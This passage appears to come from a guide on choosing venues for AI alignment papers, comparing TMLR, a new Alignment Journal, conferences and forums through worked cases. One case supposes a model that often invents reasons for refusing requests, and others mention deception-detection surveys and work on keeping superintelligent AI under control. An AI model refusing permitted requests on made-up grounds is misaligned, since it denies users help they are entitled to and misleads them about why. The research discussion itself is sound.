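Here *u*₁ to *u*ₘ are the remaining members' gains, the weights *w* are never negative, and neither is *r* for any feasible proposal. This is enough because, if at most *k* members disapprove, everyone else gains, so no term on the right is negative and she can't lose. For example, she might care equally about cost and safety, while one member cares only about cost and another only about safety. Neither shares her goals, but anything they both approve is good for her. The paper also reports experiments with existing models, but the theorem doesn't depend on them.

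The Alignment Journal's three criteria are correctness, insight and value. Correctness covers proofs, methods and arguments, and authors must state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary. Insight means improving the principled understanding of intelligent systems, which a better benchmark score usually doesn't do. A synthesis of known ideas can count as insight.

To meet the value criterion, a paper should be "the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers". The editors think a paper that could merely be useful to someone at some time belongs on a preprint server or at a venue that judges only correctness. This is the biggest difference from TMLR, which comes close to judging only correctness but also asks whether readers would be interested. To apply the value criterion, an editor has to compare a paper with everything else an alignment researcher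 could be reading. That is a judgment of significance, and editors may make it as inconsistently as the NeurIPS committees did.

The editors expect to decline several common kinds of safety paper without review:

- benchmarks and datasets
- evaluations of what models can do, or tend to do, that offer no conceptual advance
- interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
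- attacks and defenses that don't engage with theory
- surveys without deep synthesis

But the journal also welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier systems, so it might accept some evaluations. It's hard to predict which ones until it has published a few.

### Paid reviewers and public summaries

Before the Alignment Journal launched, its founders proposed paying reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The journal now pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, though the amounts may have changed. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable. At that rate, reviewing 100 papers a year would cost $300,000, so the journal will depend on donors far more than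 TMLR does.

The founders had already tried paying reviewers on a smaller project. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describes a publication for alignment research that began with nine papers from a 2024 conference and was meant to connect online forums with academia. For its second issue, the organizers set reviewer pay at rates that came to about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors afterwards. The conference's deadlines may explain the prompt reports, so the trial doesn't show that payment would solve TMLR's problem with late reviews. Payment also gives little incentive to people who can't accept it, such as many government employees, although the founders planned to let them direct the money to a nonprofit.

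Each paper in the Alignment Journal appears with a summary by one of its reviewers. In the ILIAD trial, for example, Daniel Herrmann summarized a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, which asks when an agent would choose to keep its own way of making decisions. Herrmann warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He still recommended the paper to people interested in how to evaluate decision theories. A reader deciding whether to spend a day on the paper would learn more from this summary than from knowing the paper was accepted. Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can ask for changes and withdraw the paper if the two sides can't agree.

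The Alignment Journal's founders planned to keep the rest of the review confidential and to publish reviewers' names, by default, only after acceptance. They acknowledge that a reviewer could unfairly get a good paper rejected without being exposed. Authors can't be anonymous, because the journal requires a public preprint under their names. Its homepage also lists papers under review, so outsiders can work out whose papers were withdrawn or rejected.

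| | TMLR | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Evidence supports the claims, and some readers would be interested | Correctness, insight and value |
| Evaluation of one model | Eligible | Usually declined without review |
| Negative results | Eligible if others can learn from them | Invited, especially impossibility results, counterexamples and refutations |
| Expanded conference papers | Banned | Allowed with substantial new work |
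| Reviewers per paper | At least three, unpaid | Two or three on the October list, paid |
| Authors' names | Hidden from reviewers | Public |
| What readers see | All reviews and replies | A reviewer's summary |
| Use of AI by authors | Ideas and results should come from humans | Full use planned, with authors responsible for the content |
| Route to a main conference | Yes, with a certification | None |
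| Published papers | Nearly 3,200 by the end of 2025 | None listed in October 2026 |

### Which papers this leaves to TMLR

The Alignment Journal's editors would probably decline much of the safety research that TMLR publishes, such as SURE-VQA, a benchmark for medical question answering, and Dey and colleagues' comparison of two ways of explaining one old image classifier. Raman and colleagues' study of concept bottleneck models has a better chance because they support it with theory. Wu and colleagues proved that their training method converges, but they might have to show that readers can learn something about alignment from the proof, as well as about optimization.

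For now, the Alignment Journal is also unlikely to review papers on governance, human-AI interaction or security engineering. That probably excludes Reuel and colleagues' catalog of technical governance problems, which TMLR published.

Some conceptual work may lack suitable reviewers at TMLR. The journal's scope is the study of learning, but a paper on how an agent should reason about copies of itself, or on whose values an AI system should follow, may not involve learning. A TMLR action editor could reasonably reject such a paper because the journal lacks the expertise to judge it. The Alignment Journal especially welcomes work that connects alignment to decision theory, agent foundations, social choice or moral philosophy. A more purely philosophical paper could go to Philosophy of AI, an open-access journal whose topics range from ethics to theoretical philosophy.

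Specialist reviewers also have a disadvantage, because researchers in a small field tend to share assumptions. A reviewer who already believes superintelligent AI would seek power may not ask an author to defend that premise. An author who wants to convince machine learning researchers in general might learn more from a skeptical reviewer at TMLR. If a conceptual paper tests its own prediction about trained models, TMLR's reviewers should be able to judge the experiment even if the theory is new to them.

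### When a conference is better

A conference offers a fixed decision date, publication in its proceedings and a chance to meet many researchers at once. Its reviewers judge significance, so a conference best suits a short paper with a result that most machine learning researchers would find striking.

An undecided author has a good reason to try the conference first. If it rejects the paper, she can still submit to TMLR, but once TMLR has published it, she can take it to a main conference only with a certification or as a replication. At 2024 speeds, review at NeurIPS and then at TMLR would take more than seven months, not counting revision, so if she thinks the conference is likely to reject a modest but sound paper, she would do better to start at TMLR.

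Authors without a publication record can submit fewer papers to some conferences. ICLR 2027 limits authors to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, so two newcomers who have written three papers together would have to choose one or find qualified coauthors for the others. TMLR's annual quota would let them submit all three. The ICLR rule could be a particular problem for people who enter safety research from outside academia and have no senior collaborator.

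Some conferences specifically invite alignment papers. AAAI, a large conference that covers all of AI, held a special track on alignment in 2026. The call for papers, reproduced in Language Log's *Alignment*, listed topics such as modeling diverse human preferences. A track like this should make it easier for an alignment paper to get reviewers who understand why its question matters, though the authors still have to meet a deadline.

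### Workshops, preprints and forum posts

A non-archival workshop is a good place for unfinished work. Authors can get advice before the experiments are complete and meet people working on the same problem. The Alignment Journal's founders complain that workshops are expensive to attend, filter papers poorly and don't provide the formal publications that careers require. Those are good reasons not to make a workshop the paper's only venue, but they matter less to someone who plans to submit it elsewhere afterwards.

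Preprints and forum posts are the fastest option. Many alignment researchers post on the AI Alignment Forum, which officially launched in October 2018. According to the EA Forum, its founders wanted a hub where leading researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join the field. But Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding AI alignment research* that alignment researchers share ideas across several media to exchange information quickly, which makes the field hard for young researchers to follow.

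Readers also check online work unevenly. The Alignment Journal's founders observe that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, while most get no expert review. Months before TMLR published Gema and colleagues' study of longer reasoning, a LessWrong commenter raised a serious objection to it. A less surprising paper by unknown authors might have received no comments, and a lack of comments doesn't mean that anyone has checked the work.

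Authors can post a preprint and also submit the paper to a journal. TMLR allows preprints, and the Alignment Journal requires one on a standard repository such as arXiv, so a forum post alone isn't enough there. A preprint gives readers the result right away, and peer review can correct it later.

### A theorem about agents

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a paper on the Alignment Journal's October list, proves roughly that any agent capable of pursuing many different goals must contain a model of its surroundings. Earlier work had shown that an outsider could approximately reconstruct such an agent's environment just by querying the agent. That proof assumed that the agent never acts randomly and can observe its whole environment. The new paper drops both assumptions and weakens the requirement that the agent be general.

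The Alignment Journal is the best fit for a theorem whose significance doesn't depend on any current model. Its editors are looking for reviewers who can check the proof and understand why the question matters. A proof found by an AI system is another reason to avoid TMLR, which expects results to come from humans.

An author who submits to a new journal gives up an established venue. Her paper could be among the first the journal publishes, and a hiring committee may never have heard of the journal. Recognition takes time, and even TMLR needed nearly three years to get into Scopus.

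If she needs a publication that employers already recognize, another venue would suit her better. If the theorem concerns learning, TMLR would be suitable, and so would Algorithmic Learning Theory, a specialist conference. The conference's latest deadline was October 12, 2026, so she would probably have to wait until the next autumn. Its *Submission instructions* set no page limit but warn that reviewers may stop reading after 12 pages, so she would need to explain her main result before then.

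A researcher could later send the Alignment Journal a substantially expanded version of a conference paper. New theoretical results might be enough, but adding proofs omitted from the conference version would not.

### An evaluation of one new model

Suppose a team finds that a model released last week often invents reasons for refusing requests. People deciding whether to use the model need to know now, so the team should post a preprint immediately, along with a short forum post inviting criticism. If the finding could help attackers, the team should tell the developer first.

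The team can then submit the full paper to TMLR. The paper should meet TMLR's criteria if it limits its claim to the version of the model it tested and other researchers could learn from the result. Review will probably take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then, but the paper will still accurately describe how that version behaved. From January 2027 TMLR will expect more ambitious projects, so the team would be wise to explain how the evaluation could help people test later models.

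If the team chooses TMLR, it gives up the chance to submit the paper to a conference, where more people might see it. It should try a conference first if the same behavior appears in models from several developers, since more reviewers would then consider the finding important. The Alignment Journal would probably want a general explanation of why models invent reasons and a way to test it, not just results from more models.

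### A failed replication

Suppose a published study reports that training a model to explain its reasoning made it more honest, but a second team repeats the experiment and finds no improvement. The second team should first send its results to the original researchers, who may spot a difference in the setup. If the new result holds up and the team can show where the method works and where it fails, TMLR is the best venue, and the team may be able to present the paper at NeurIPS through the reproducibility track.

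By submitting to TMLR, the team gives up a fixed decision date and some control over who reads its paper. People who saw the original study at a conference may never hear that it failed to replicate.

The choice would change if the original paper had claimed a general guarantee, for example that the training prevents a certain kind of lie in any model that meets some condition. A counterexample would then refute the guarantee, and the Alignment Journal explicitly invites such papers. The team would need to explain which assumption is false or which step of the argument fails. A different score on one model is unlikely to be enough, because it stops being useful once that model is replaced.

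If a study was too small to rule out a useful improvement, a workshop paper or forum post would be a better place for its inconclusive result.

### A 70-page survey

A 70-page survey of methods for detecting deception in language models would be far too long for the main conferences, and JMLR would ask the authors to justify its length. TMLR is the natural choice, since it has published even longer safety surveys.

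If the group submits its survey to TMLR, it can be less sure that the unpaid reviewers have checked every page. Under the Alignment Journal's proposed rates, a reviewer would earn $1,500 for an ordinary review of the same survey, which is a much better reason to read it all. But the journal's founders recognize that paying by the page could lead editors with limited budgets to favor short papers, and have suggested they might cap the length they pay for.

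The choice of journal depends on whether the deception survey reaches a conclusion that its sources don't. *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, on the Alignment Journal's October list, examines the limitations of 23 approaches to keeping superintelligent AI under control. It finds several promising but warns that controllable systems may have to be less capable. If the deception survey showed that most detection methods depend on one doubtful assumption, the Alignment Journal would be worth trying first. If it mainly organizes the literature and identifies open problems, it belongs in TMLR. Neither journal suits a survey that the group plans to keep updating.
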